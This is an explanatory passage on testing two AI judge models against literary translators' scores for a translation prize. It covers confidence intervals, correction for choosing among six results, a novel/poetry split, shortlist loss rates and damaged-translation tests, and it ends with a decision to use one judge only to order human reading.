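The organisers pick one passage from each of 100 entries (60 novels and 40 books of poetry). Three literary translators independently score every passage from 0 to 100. Two judge models then score the passages with each of three prompts. The organisers run each combination of model and prompt three times and average the results. The table shows each combination's correlation (Pearson's *r*) with the translators' average score, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

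| Prompt | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.48 (0.31–0.62) | 0.55 (0.40–0.67) |
| List of errors | 0.36 (0.18–0.52) | 0.41 (0.23–0.56) |
| Questions about literary quality | 0.62 (0.48–0.73) | 0.44 (0.27–0.59) |

The intervals come from a standard conversion that makes the uncertainty in a correlation roughly symmetrical. For the best result,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+0.62}{1-0.62} = 0.725, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{100-3}} = 0.526 \text{ to } 0.924,$$

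and converting these limits back gives 0.48 to 0.73. The calculation assumes that the passages are independent. If the organisers had taken five passages from each of 20 books, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

Judge 1 does best with the literary questions, while Judge 2 does best with a single score. If both had been tested with only one prompt, either could have come out ahead, depending on the prompt. The difference between 0.62 and 0.55 is also too small to show, from 100 passages, which is really better.

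The best of six results is likely to be partly due to luck. A simple correction for choosing among six replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 2.64. The organisers apply this correction to the winning combination and split the results by genre.

| Passages | Correlation | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.76 |
| 60 novels | 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| 40 books of poetry | 0.35 | −0.07 to 0.66 |

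The judge meets the standard overall and for novels, but not for poetry. If the organisers had looked only at the overall figure, they would have used the judge for both genres.

The experts would shortlist 12 of the 60 novels, and rejecting the judge's lower half unread would lose one of them. That loss rate (8%) seems acceptable, but with only 12 such novels the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 35%. The organisers would need about 30 novels worth shortlisting to rule out a loss rate above 10%, even if none of them fell in the judge's lower half. If one novel in five is that good, the experts would have to rate about 150 to find 30.

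The organisers also test the judge on 40 pairs, each containing a professional translation of a novel and a damaged copy of that translation. The judge prefers the undamaged translation in all 20 pairs where the copy changes or omits part of the meaning, but in only 13 of the 20 where the copy loses the narrator's voice. Random guessing would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time.

The organisers decide to use Judge 1, with the literary questions, to set the reading order for novels. Every novel still gets a human reader, who doesn't see the score, and the organisers move a random selection from the bottom of the list to the top so that a novel with an unusual voice isn't always read last. The poetry entries go to readers in random order. If the organisers change the prompt or the provider replaces the model, they must run the test again, though they can reuse the experts' ratings.
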